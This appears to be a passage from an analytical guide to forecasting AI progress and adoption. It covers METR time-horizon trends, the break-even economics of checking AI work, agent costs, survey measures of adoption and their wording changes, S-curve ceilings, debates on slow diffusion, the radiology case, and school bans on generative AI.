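Past data can't determine the shape of a curve outside their range. METR found that an exponential fitted its data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but forecasters still disagree about whether doublings will speed up. The assumed shape can affect a forecast more than the data do. One version of the *AI 2027* model started with a doubling time of 4.5 months and made each doubling 10% shorter than the last. The doubling times add up to 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, after which the horizon, the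 length of task an AI can complete, is infinite. The date would be the same even if today's AI could manage only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds. *AI 2027* does give a reason to expect some speed-up, which is that an AI that eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length must have an infinite horizon, but this doesn't determine when that will happen.

The trend also depends on its causes continuing, and slower growth in computing power would probably lengthen the doubling time.

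The most serious objection is that benchmark results may be becoming a worse guide to real work. Developers have trained models heavily on tasks that a computer can check, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that the faster progress it finds since 2024 may not extend to other tasks. METR's November tests included some that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)).

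*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, estimated METR-style horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in real work, and 41 times as long as the one Google found. Naam also reports that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

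If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would only push the forecast dates back by five doublings, or about 20 months with a four-month doubling time. A widening gap would be a much bigger problem, because the benchmark's doubling time would then not apply to real work at all.

Naam's evidence for a widening gap covers a few months, and the benchmark side of the comparison is partly reconstructed from the Epoch index rather than measured by METR. Staff also tend to hand over harder work as the tools improve, which would hold the measured horizon down even if the models were getting much better. The freelance index has risen quickly, even though human judges score it and most of its projects are not code. AI companies could best settle the matter by publishing the success rate on a fixed mix of internal tasks every quarter. Anthropic, whose progress worries forecasters most, has released less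 of this data than OpenAI.

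## Working out whether using the system pays

Whether using an AI system saves money depends on the cost of checking its work and the cost of the errors that get through, as well as on how often it succeeds at real work. A forecaster can use these costs to calculate the break-even point, the success rate at which using the system costs the same as paying a person.

### The break-even success rate

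Suppose a company can pay a person h dollars to do a task. Alternatively, it can pay a dollars for an AI system to attempt the task and r dollars for someone to check the result. The system succeeds with probability p. If the checker catches every failure and a person then does the task from scratch, the expected cost of using the system is

a + r + (1 − p)h

The company always pays for the attempt and the check, but pays for the person only when the system fails. This total is less than h when

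p > (a + r) ÷ h

With a = $5, r = $25 and h = $100, the break-even success rate is 30%, so a system that fails at two tasks out of three would still save a little money.

Checkers also miss things. Suppose one failure in ten slips past the checker and costs the company $1,000. The average failure then costs 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $190, and the expected cost of using the system is $30 + (1 − p) × $190. That is less than $100 only if p is above about 63%. In general, if F is the average cost of a failure, the system pays when

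p > 1 − (h − a − r) ÷ F

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| The AI's attempt is free | 61% |
| A check costs $10 instead of $25 | 55% |
| The checker misses one failure in 50 instead of one in ten | 41% |
| A missed failure costs $10,000 instead of $1,000 | 94% |

Making the AI free barely changes the break-even success rate here, but the quality of checking and the cost of errors move it by 20 or 30 percentage points. Two forecasters who agree about a model's score can therefore disagree by years about when companies will use it. If the odds of success double every six months, raising the success rate from 41% to 94% takes more than two years.

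A fair comparison also counts the mistakes people make. If the person in the example makes a $1,000 mistake in one task out of 50, the human alternative costs an average of $120 per task, and the break-even point falls from 63% to 57%.

The rule applies to one kind of task at a time. GPT-5 was reliable on some METR tasks near its time horizon and consistently failed others. A company that can tell in advance which tasks the system does reliably can make money on them even if the average success rate is below break-even.

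A short pilot is a poor way to measure rare errors. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) shows that after 12 independent trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 trials without a failure.

### Checkers decide how hard to look

The formula treats the cost of checking and the share of missed errors as fixed, but both depend on the checker's effort. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a formal model in which closer checking costs more but catches more errors, and the worker and the employer may value a correct result differently.

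Suppose the system in the example above succeeds 80% of the time. A $25 check that catches nine failures in ten brings the expected cost to $68 a task. A $5 skim that catches half of the failures brings it to $120, more than a person would have cost. A reviewer who never hears about the missed errors notices only the time saved by skimming. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes shallow review as the rational response when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. It also reports experiments in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the cost of an error was more obvious. Most of that evidence comes from people reviewing suggestions, so it may not carry over to agents that act on their own.

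Checking also becomes less worthwhile as models improve. In the example, skipping the check becomes cheaper once the system succeeds about 97% of the time. At 99%, a task costs $15 on average unchecked and about $32 checked, but skipping the check lets through ten times as many $1,000 errors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the incentive to skip checks will grow, because computing makes automation cheaper while longer tasks and scarce experts make verification more expensive. Accident forecasters therefore can't assume that a more reliable model will cause proportionately less harm.

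AI can do some of the checking. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that with one AI critic reviewing its work, an agent reached 62.7% accuracy on the benchmark Terminal-Bench at 47 cents an attempt. With four critics, it reached 65.8% at 62 cents. On a task that costs $100 to redo, three extra points of success are worth about $3, far more than the extra 15 cents. But more checking doesn't always help. A second round of review raised one model's accuracy from 59.5% to 70.2% and lowered another's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

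### Setup costs and the 23% estimate

Whether the system pays also depends on how many jobs the setup cost is spread over. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* works through a case with $100,000 in setup costs, $100 in other costs per job and staff who cost $150 an hour. To break even, the AI has to save 67 hours per job if the company does 10 jobs, but only 14 hours if it does 50.

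Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), a team led from MIT, applied similar reasoning to the whole US economy in *Beyond AI Exposure*. They identified 420 work tasks that computer vision (AI that interprets images) might do, such as inspecting products for defects, and asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be. They then estimated the five-year cost of a system that accurate and compared it with the pay it would save. Firms would find it worth automating work that accounts for only 23% of the pay for these tasks, or 0.4% of all pay in US non-farm businesses. The economist Daron Acemoglu later used the 23% figure in a widely quoted calculation of AI's effect on productivity.

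Their example is a small bakery whose five bakers spend about 6% of their time checking that ingredients haven't spoiled. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. The team's standard estimate for a vision system is $1.77 million to build, plus about $243,000 a year to maintain. The bakery would therefore keep having its bakers do the checks, even if the system detected spoiled ingredients just as well.

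If a single system did each task for every business in the country, the share of vision work worth automating would rise from 23% to 88%, because more businesses would share the cost of a system with the same capability. Falling costs would raise the share more slowly. Even if the cost of a system halved every year, it would take until 2026 for half of that work to be worth automating, and until after 2042 at a 10% annual decline.

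The 23% is a 2024 estimate for computer vision, and it counts only systems that replace a person on a whole task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by several members of the same team, also covers systems that do part of a task. It finds that firms building their own systems could cost-effectively save 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks, with 2.4 points coming from full automation and 8.4 from partial automation. If one system served the whole economy, the figure would be 99.6%. The two papers model costs differently, so the lower firm-level figure doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive since 2024.

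Partial automation is often cheapest because the last gains in accuracy cost the most. In Li and colleagues' model, a small system can automate 80% of the work of sorting images into two categories. A system with 20 times as many parameters (its adjustable internal numbers), four times the data and five times the training automates 91%. With 500 categories, the small system automates only 35% and the larger one 75%.

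The biggest change since 2024 is in who pays the setup costs. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that general-purpose models would displace specialized ones entirely, partly because firms keep their images private and partly because progress might slow. The privacy point still holds, but progress has not slowed. A bakery can now send photographs to a general model and pay by use, so its main remaining costs are the camera, the installation and the checking. This puts it somewhere between the firm-level and economy-wide estimates. That range, from 11% to almost 100%, is too wide to forecast from without knowing how much setup each firm still has to do itself.

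### METR's trials with software developers

Forecasters often ask users how much time AI saves them, and the answers can be badly wrong. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers each listed real tasks from a large software project they had worked on for an average of five years. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

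The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The break-even rule helps explain the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. At that rate, using AI saves time only if prompting, waiting and checking take less than 44% of the time needed to write the code by hand. People who know a million-line project well write its code quickly, so there was little time to save. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a lot.

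METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust its results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

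The tasks missing from the trial are the ones on which AI saves the most time, so the true speed-up was probably larger than measured. METR thinks developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. The 19% slowdown was measured with models from early 2025, so it is not a fact about current AI.

METR's newest design gives every participant AI, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models on a single task, so it doesn't measure how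 much time either saves over working without AI.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR checked seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public output from two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

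Speedups can overstate the value of AI because people also use it for work they would otherwise have skipped. METR's example is a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but isn't important to the project. In the break-even formula, h should be what the company would have been willing to pay for the task. If it would never have paid for a week of dashboard-building, it hasn't saved a week's wages. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a related study, which found that developers write much more code with AI but that the amount of software they release rises less.

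### Cheaper tokens, dearer tasks

Estimates of *a*, the cost of an attempt, go out of date quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and late 2025. The price fell by a factor of five to ten each year, although the software engineering data were too sparse to establish that it fell there at all.

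Over the same period, the cost of running a benchmark on the latest models stayed flat or rose. Some models cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified. Developers had moved to larger models that reason for longer and so use many more tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for. Tasks that AI could already do became much cheaper, but getting the best available performance did not.

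Other estimates of the price decline vary widely. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, and cautioned that the fastest declines might not last. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figure partly to counting all the tokens a model uses, since a reasoning model can have a low price per token but a high price per answer. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. These declines are much slower, probably because a provider's cheap model also gets much better each year. The fivefold to tenfold decline applies to a task that AI can already do, while Du's figures apply to a company that keeps upgrading within the same tier.

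In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether AI was becoming more expensive relative to people on the hardest tasks. He used a METR chart of performance against spending to work out the cost of an agent per hour of human work it could replace. At their most economical, agents cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities, where OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks that take a person an hour and a half.

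Ord's figures for GPT-5 illustrate the break-even rule near that limit. On tasks that take a person 45 minutes, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour, or $10 per attempt, compared with $90 for a person. If an engineer spends 15 minutes, or $30, checking each attempt, GPT-5 breaks even at a 44% success rate. An agent succeeds half the time at its time horizon, so GPT-5 would just about pay, provided that the engineer catches every failure. On two-hour tasks it cost $120 an hour, the same as the engineer, and still failed half the time.

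Ord concludes that hourly costs at the frontier are rising exponentially and that practical use will lag increasingly behind METR's trend. The evidence is thin, because he used only a few models and the OpenAI prices were estimates that he suspects were several times too high. His method probably also overstates costs, because it divides a spending limit by the time horizon the model reaches under that limit. A higher limit extends the horizon partly by letting the model finish some very long, expensive tasks, so a typical two-hour task may cost much less than the limit.

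Forecasters can still allow for a delay between an agent's first success at a task and its affordable use. If the agent costs $350 an hour when it first manages the task, and the price falls fivefold each year, the price will take about two years to reach $12, a tenth of the engineer's rate. If it falls tenfold each year, it will take a year and a half. Forecasters don't need to allow for this delay if the agent is cheap from the start.

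### The customer's saving and the provider's margin

The price a that the customer pays for an attempt is revenue for the AI provider, whose margin is a minus the cost of running the model. In the example with careful checking and an 80% success rate, the customer pays the provider $5 and saves $32 a task. If the attempt costs the provider $2 to run, its margin is $3. If it costs $8, the provider loses $3 each time, though the customer still saves $32.

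The customer's saving is the better guide to whether people will want the system, and the provider's margin to whether the price can last. A loss-making price doesn't necessarily doom the product. If the provider tripled its price to $15, the customer's break-even point would rise only from 63% to 68%, because checking and errors make up most of the cost. A customer whose agent spends hundreds of dollars on each task would feel the same increase much more. (With a robotaxi, the passenger compares fares and the operator is in the provider's position.)

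Providers seldom publish their margin on a particular model. A company's overall profit or loss, such as Anthropic's, is a different figure because it includes the cost of training new models. Gundlach and colleagues compare closed models with open-weight ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the running cost. In one mid-performance band, the price of closed models dropped suddenly while the price of open ones did not, which suggests that providers were cutting their margins.

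A margin cut helps customers as much as a technical advance, but a provider can't keep repeating it. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and found that better algorithms reduced prices by a factor of about three a year. A forecaster who extends the full fivefold to tenfold decline for several years assumes that hardware will keep getting cheaper and that providers still have margins to cut.

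## Forecasting how fast AI is taken up

Even an AI system that pays for itself can take years to spread. Forecasters also have to decide what counts as adoption, since figures published in 2026 range from about 6% to nearly 90%.

### Four measures of adoption

Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly survey measures generative AI use and how many work hours AI assists. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the results on FRED as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and discusses them in the FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?* The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the answers. The best public source on tasks handed over to AI is the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by how much the user delegates.

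| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | 44.6% (summer 2024) | 61.8% (spring 2026) |
| US employers that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% (late 2024) | 6.3% (spring 2026) |
| Claude chat conversations in which the user hands over the task | 41% (January 2025) | 45% (November 2025) |

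The share of people who use AI is high because someone who asks for one recipe counts as much as a programmer who uses AI all day. The share also varies between pollsters. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of adults use AI chatbots, while Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) found that 64% had used AI tools in the past month. Pew asked only about chatbots, and its sample includes people over 64, who tend to use them less.

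The share of work hours assisted by AI is much smaller than the share of people who use it, because most users use it for only a small part of the week. In spring 2026, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for their jobs in the previous week. If they work average hours, AI helped them for about 16% of those hours, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. Assisted hours have grown by half since late 2024, and roughly three quarters of that growth came from new users rather than from more use per user.

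The Census Bureau counts every employer equally, so a small landscaping business carries as much weight as a large bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when weighted by employment. Surveys that count a large company as a user if any part of it uses AI get much higher figures. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) compares the 18% with 78% in an Atlanta Fed survey that covered the same weeks and weighted firms by number of employees.

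Another estimate comes from payment records. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains that these records cover customers of Ramp, a company that provides payment cards and expense software, so they aren't a sample of all businesses. They also miss free tools, and a firm may pay for subscriptions that its staff rarely use. Benaich also cites McKinsey's adoption figure of nearly nine in ten, from a worldwide survey where more than a third of respondents worked at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue.

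*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years.

In its index, Anthropic counts a task as handed over when the user gives Claude an instruction and adds little beyond corrections. Anthropic (2026) put the share of such conversations in its chat app at 41% in January 2025, 49% in August and 45% in November. The next edition reported a slight rise by February in conversations where the person and Claude work together (Anthropic, 2026).

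Coding work was moving from the chat app to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a falling share of delegation in the chat app doesn't show that people are delegating less overall. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that the median chat that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt.

The index also covers only Claude conversations, not all work. If users handed AI 45% of the work hours it assists, that would be about 3% of American work hours. This estimate is crude because the share of conversations may differ from the share of hours, and Claude's users are unusually technical.

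Chat logs are also a poor guide to which jobs use AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared their survey with studies of Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot logs and found that no two of the four sources agreed closely. Researchers had classified more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task that official job descriptions list only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. A lawyer who edits a contract is doing legal work, but the researchers usually didn't know the user's job.

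Assisted work hours also don't measure how much work agents do, which will matter more as agents improve. An employee who supervises agents all day has 100% of their hours assisted, whether they supervise two agents or twenty. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. A forecaster who expects agents to work largely alone should therefore forecast agent hours separately.

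### When the question changes

A forecast of AI adoption by firms can fail because the Census Bureau changes its survey question. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that adoption by this measure rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then asked about "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to about 18%. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to have nearly doubled in a few weeks.

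Because of an executive order by President Trump, the Bureau has asked firms about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October 2026, with a note that this was formerly called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, documents both changes. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that more firms gave that answer after the wording changed. The early October figure of 24.6% is the last one under the old wording, and it may take several surveys to find out how much the new wording affects the results. As with OpenAI's revised risk ratings, a resolution criterion should include a rule for what happens if the source changes.

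Short-term changes in adoption can also mislead. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data in which AI use at large firms seemed to be falling, from about 14% to 12%. A year later, Willison found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI under the broader question, up from about 30% in February. The change in wording may explain most of the difference between 12% and 40.7%, but it does not explain the rise since February.

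Firms' plans are a better guide for the next six months. A Federal Reserve (2026) note reports that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that use matched this by the end of June. Last winter, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months. U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that use was still between 17% and 20% up to early May, but by October it had passed 22%, at most a few months later than planned.

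### Why early data fit many ceilings

Many technologies spread along an S-curve. Adoption is slow at first, speeds up as people copy one another, and slows again when few potential users remain. The logistic formula is the simplest description:

A(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

A is the share using the technology at time t, K is the ceiling, r sets the speed and t₀ is when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The marketing researcher Frank Bass proposed a related model in 1969 that gives a reason for the shape:

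new users per year = (p + q × A ÷ K) × (K − A)

Here p is the yearly chance that a non-user adopts the technology without influence from others, and q is how strongly existing users raise that chance. A 1990 review by Sultan, Farley and Lehmann of past applications found averages of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. With those values, the number of new users per year peaks about six years after launch.

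Early in a logistic curve, A grows almost exponentially. The data then give a good estimate of r, but they don't show whether the ceiling is low and close or high and far away. The table illustrates how severe this problem can be for assisted work hours, using three logistic curves that all pass exactly through 4.1% in November 2024 and 6.3% in May 2026.

| Assumed ceiling | November 2027 | November 2030 | November 2035 |
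|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of work hours | 8.1% | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| 40% | 9.4% | 18.0% | 32.4% |
| 100% | 9.6% | 20.7% | 54.2% |

The curves with ceilings of 40% and 100% differ by only 0.2 points in 2027, which is too little for any survey of this kind to detect. By 2035 they differ by 22 points.

A forecast can remain uncertain even with more data points. The survey has eight quarterly figures for the share of people who use generative AI. Logistic curves with ceilings of 75% and 100% both fit those figures to within 0.7 percentage points on average, but they give forecasts of 74% and 90% for the end of 2030.

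Forecasts of how fast AI is taken up can change quickly. In January 2026, Anthropic compared usage in US states in August and November 2025 and estimated that usage per person would be equal across the country in two to five years, compared with about half a century for earlier technologies. With three more months of data, Anthropic raised its estimate to five to nine years.

The ceiling can also rise. It depends on how much work AI can do at a success rate above the break-even point, so better or cheaper models raise it, while the formula treats it as fixed. Forecasters should therefore estimate the ceiling from capability and cost, and use adoption data mainly to estimate the speed. (Supply sets the pace instead for products such as robotaxis, because nobody can ride in a car that Waymo hasn't built.)

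### LEAP's forecast of work hours

In 2025 the LEAP panel forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist. The median expert expected 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. The median member of the public expected 10% in 2030.

Murphy and colleagues disclose a problem with the 2% baseline that panelists saw, which came from an early version of Bick, Blandin and Deming's paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts' figure for 2025 was therefore about the same as the later version's midpoint for a year earlier. It's unclear how much this affected their figure for 2030. An expert who expected use to grow ninefold would have forecast 18% from a baseline of 2% but 37% from 4.1%, while one who simply thought that a sixth or so of work seemed plausible would have given the same number either way.

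The experts' forecast of 18% for 2030 still looks reasonable. If assisted hours keep rising by the same number of percentage points each year, they will reach 8.5% in November 2027 and about 13% in November 2030. If they keep rising by the same percentage each year, they will reach 9.7% and 23% on those dates. The experts' forecast is about midway between the two figures for 2030, but their 8% for 2027 now looks slightly low. The public's forecast of 10% for 2030 would require growth to slow from about 1.5 points a year to 0.8.

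All of this depends on the survey's method staying the same, because the range for late 2024 is wider than the total growth measured since then.

### The case for slow diffusion

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known argument that new technologies spread slowly in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft along the length of the building, and belts connected it to each machine. Owners often replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, which saved a little power. The large gains came later, when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But that usually meant building a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still worked. In 1899, 17 years after Edison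 opened his first power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to supply half.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over almost two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, although newer technologies arrived sooner. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich ones, but that the gap in how intensively they use them has grown. A technology can therefore arrive quickly without being used heavily, as generative AI has in American offices.

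Narayanan and Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products, the first use of those products, and the changes organizations make around them. The organizational changes are slow because people must learn new skills, firms must rewrite procedures, and lawmakers must decide who is liable. In high-stakes work, safety also limits the pace. One of their examples is a sepsis detection tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals. It did well in the company's own tests, but an outside study found that it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms.

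*AI as Normal Technology* also argues that headline adoption figures can overstate how much people use AI. It cites an early version of Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey, which found that about 40% of adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks gives the example of a robot-mapping method he helped invent in 1985, which took about thirty years to become practical. But researchers spent most of those years making it work on affordable hardware, so the example is weak evidence about how quickly customers adopt something that already works.

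### The reply

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, compared generative AI with earlier technologies, counting from each one's first mass-market product. It found that overall use of generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, but use at work had spread only about as fast as the PC.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that comparing the adoption of AI with that of PCs ignores price and intensity of use. A PC cost a household a large sum in the 1980s, while anyone with a phone can open ChatGPT for free, so using ChatGPT is a less serious commitment. But this is also a reason to expect later models to spread quickly, because AI spreads faster partly because users already own the equipment, and they will still own it when the next model is released.

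Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies struggle to use chatbots because they have to build new workflows around them, but that a future "drop-in remote worker" would need much less of this work. A company that hires a remote accountant provides a laptop, some passwords and a manager, but doesn't redesign its finance department. Similarly, an AI that could read the company's documents, ask colleagues questions and learn from its mistakes would do most of its own integration. If so, adoption could be slow for years and then jump, and a forecast extrapolated from the slow years would miss the jump.

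Even remote workers need supervision, though, and a company can take on only as many as it can manage. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, where non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Aschenbrenner's argument also applies only to remote work. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. Those jobs pay 46% of all wages, so automating them all would be an enormous change, but it would leave most jobs to people.

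### What evidence would decide

People who do the same task adopt AI at different rates despite having access to the same models, which suggests that capability is not the main bottleneck. Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". Four in five occupations have adoption rates above 20%, but in no task do more than 70% of workers use AI. Researchers' predictions of which occupations AI would affect most explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in actual use between occupations, depending on the prediction. Clerical workers use AI much less than predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills.

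Evidence from the companies that use AI most also supports David's account. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces. Yotzov and colleagues found higher usage at younger firms, which have fewer old procedures to replace. This is weaker evidence, because the founders of younger firms may also be keener on new tools.

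Bick and colleagues found signs that adoption speeds itself up. People who had used generative AI for longer used it for more of their tasks, and people who used it at work were more likely to use it elsewhere. If the main obstacle is learning the first use, the shallow adoption of 2026 should deepen without much reorganization.

This evidence favors the slow view for AI that assists people. It can't refute Aschenbrenner's argument, because no current system can do a whole remote job. The best agent still falls short of professional standards on most of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. The clearest test will be the first occupation in which an agent can do nearly everything a remote employee does, most likely a branch of software development. If adoption there depends on reorganization, firms that have not changed their procedures should still be using agents for only a minority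 of the work two or three years later. If Aschenbrenner is right, those firms should catch up within months with the ones that have reorganized.

The national survey could provide evidence sooner. Every curve in the table above stays below 10% of work hours in November 2027. If the survey asks the same questions then and finds a figure well above 10%, that would mean growth had accelerated, and the slow view would be less plausible.

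### Radiology

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would be better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. He was forecasting capability and drawing a conclusion about employment from that forecast.

The capability forecast was partly right. In 2017 a Stanford team reported that its program detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, published in 2025, radiologists with AI support found 29% more breast cancers and did 44% less reading than under the usual practice of having two radiologists read each scan.

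Most of the software could do much less than a radiologist. In a 2025 article in the magazine Works in Progress, Deena Mousa counted more than 700 radiology models cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Each typically looks for one or a few conditions in one kind of scan. A model's accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital whose scanners or patients differ from those in its training data. A hospital would need dozens of products to cover a day's work, and a radiologist would still have to sign the reports.

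Meanwhile the number of radiologists grew. According to Mousa, American training programs offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. The New York Times reported the same year that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

Radiologists also plan scans, talk to other doctors and patients, and carry out procedures. One study that Mousa cites found that they spent only 36% of their time reading images. If AI halved that time, each radiologist could handle about 22% more patients. If the number of scans grew by 4% a year, five years of growth would use up the extra capacity, and hospitals would need as many radiologists as before.

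Reading scans faster can increase the number of scans ordered. When American hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists could read more scans a day, and Mousa reports that the use of imaging rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2008. Doctors order more scans when results come back in an hour instead of a day, and an aging population needs more scans regardless of how fast they are read.

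Radiology doesn't prove that AI will always increase demand for the people it assists. Patients can use only so many scans, and demand for radiologists could fall if regulators and insurers allowed software to report most scans on its own. But a forecaster in 2016 could have avoided the mistake by asking what share of the job was reading images, who had to sign the report, and how the number of scans changes when reading gets cheaper.

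### Rules can reverse uptake

The logistic and Bass curves never fall, but adoption can, because governments and institutions can ban uses that people have already adopted. In September 2026, Education Week reported that the two largest US school districts had announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

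The models had not become less capable, and many were free for students. A forecaster who extrapolated from past AI use in classrooms would have missed the bans, for the same reason that a forecaster couldn't have predicted Waymo's freeway pause from its record of safe driving.

Such rules can have a large local effect but a small national one. The bans cover roughly a million of the country's about 49 million public school students, so even perfect enforcement would cut the national share of students who use AI by two percentage points at most. The larger risk to a forecast is that other districts copy them. Two large districts that act in the same month are probably responding to something other districts also face, such as pressure from parents.

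Bans can also be short-lived. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023 and lifted the restriction about four months later. An estimate of classroom use in 2028 should therefore allow for districts lifting bans as well as imposing them.

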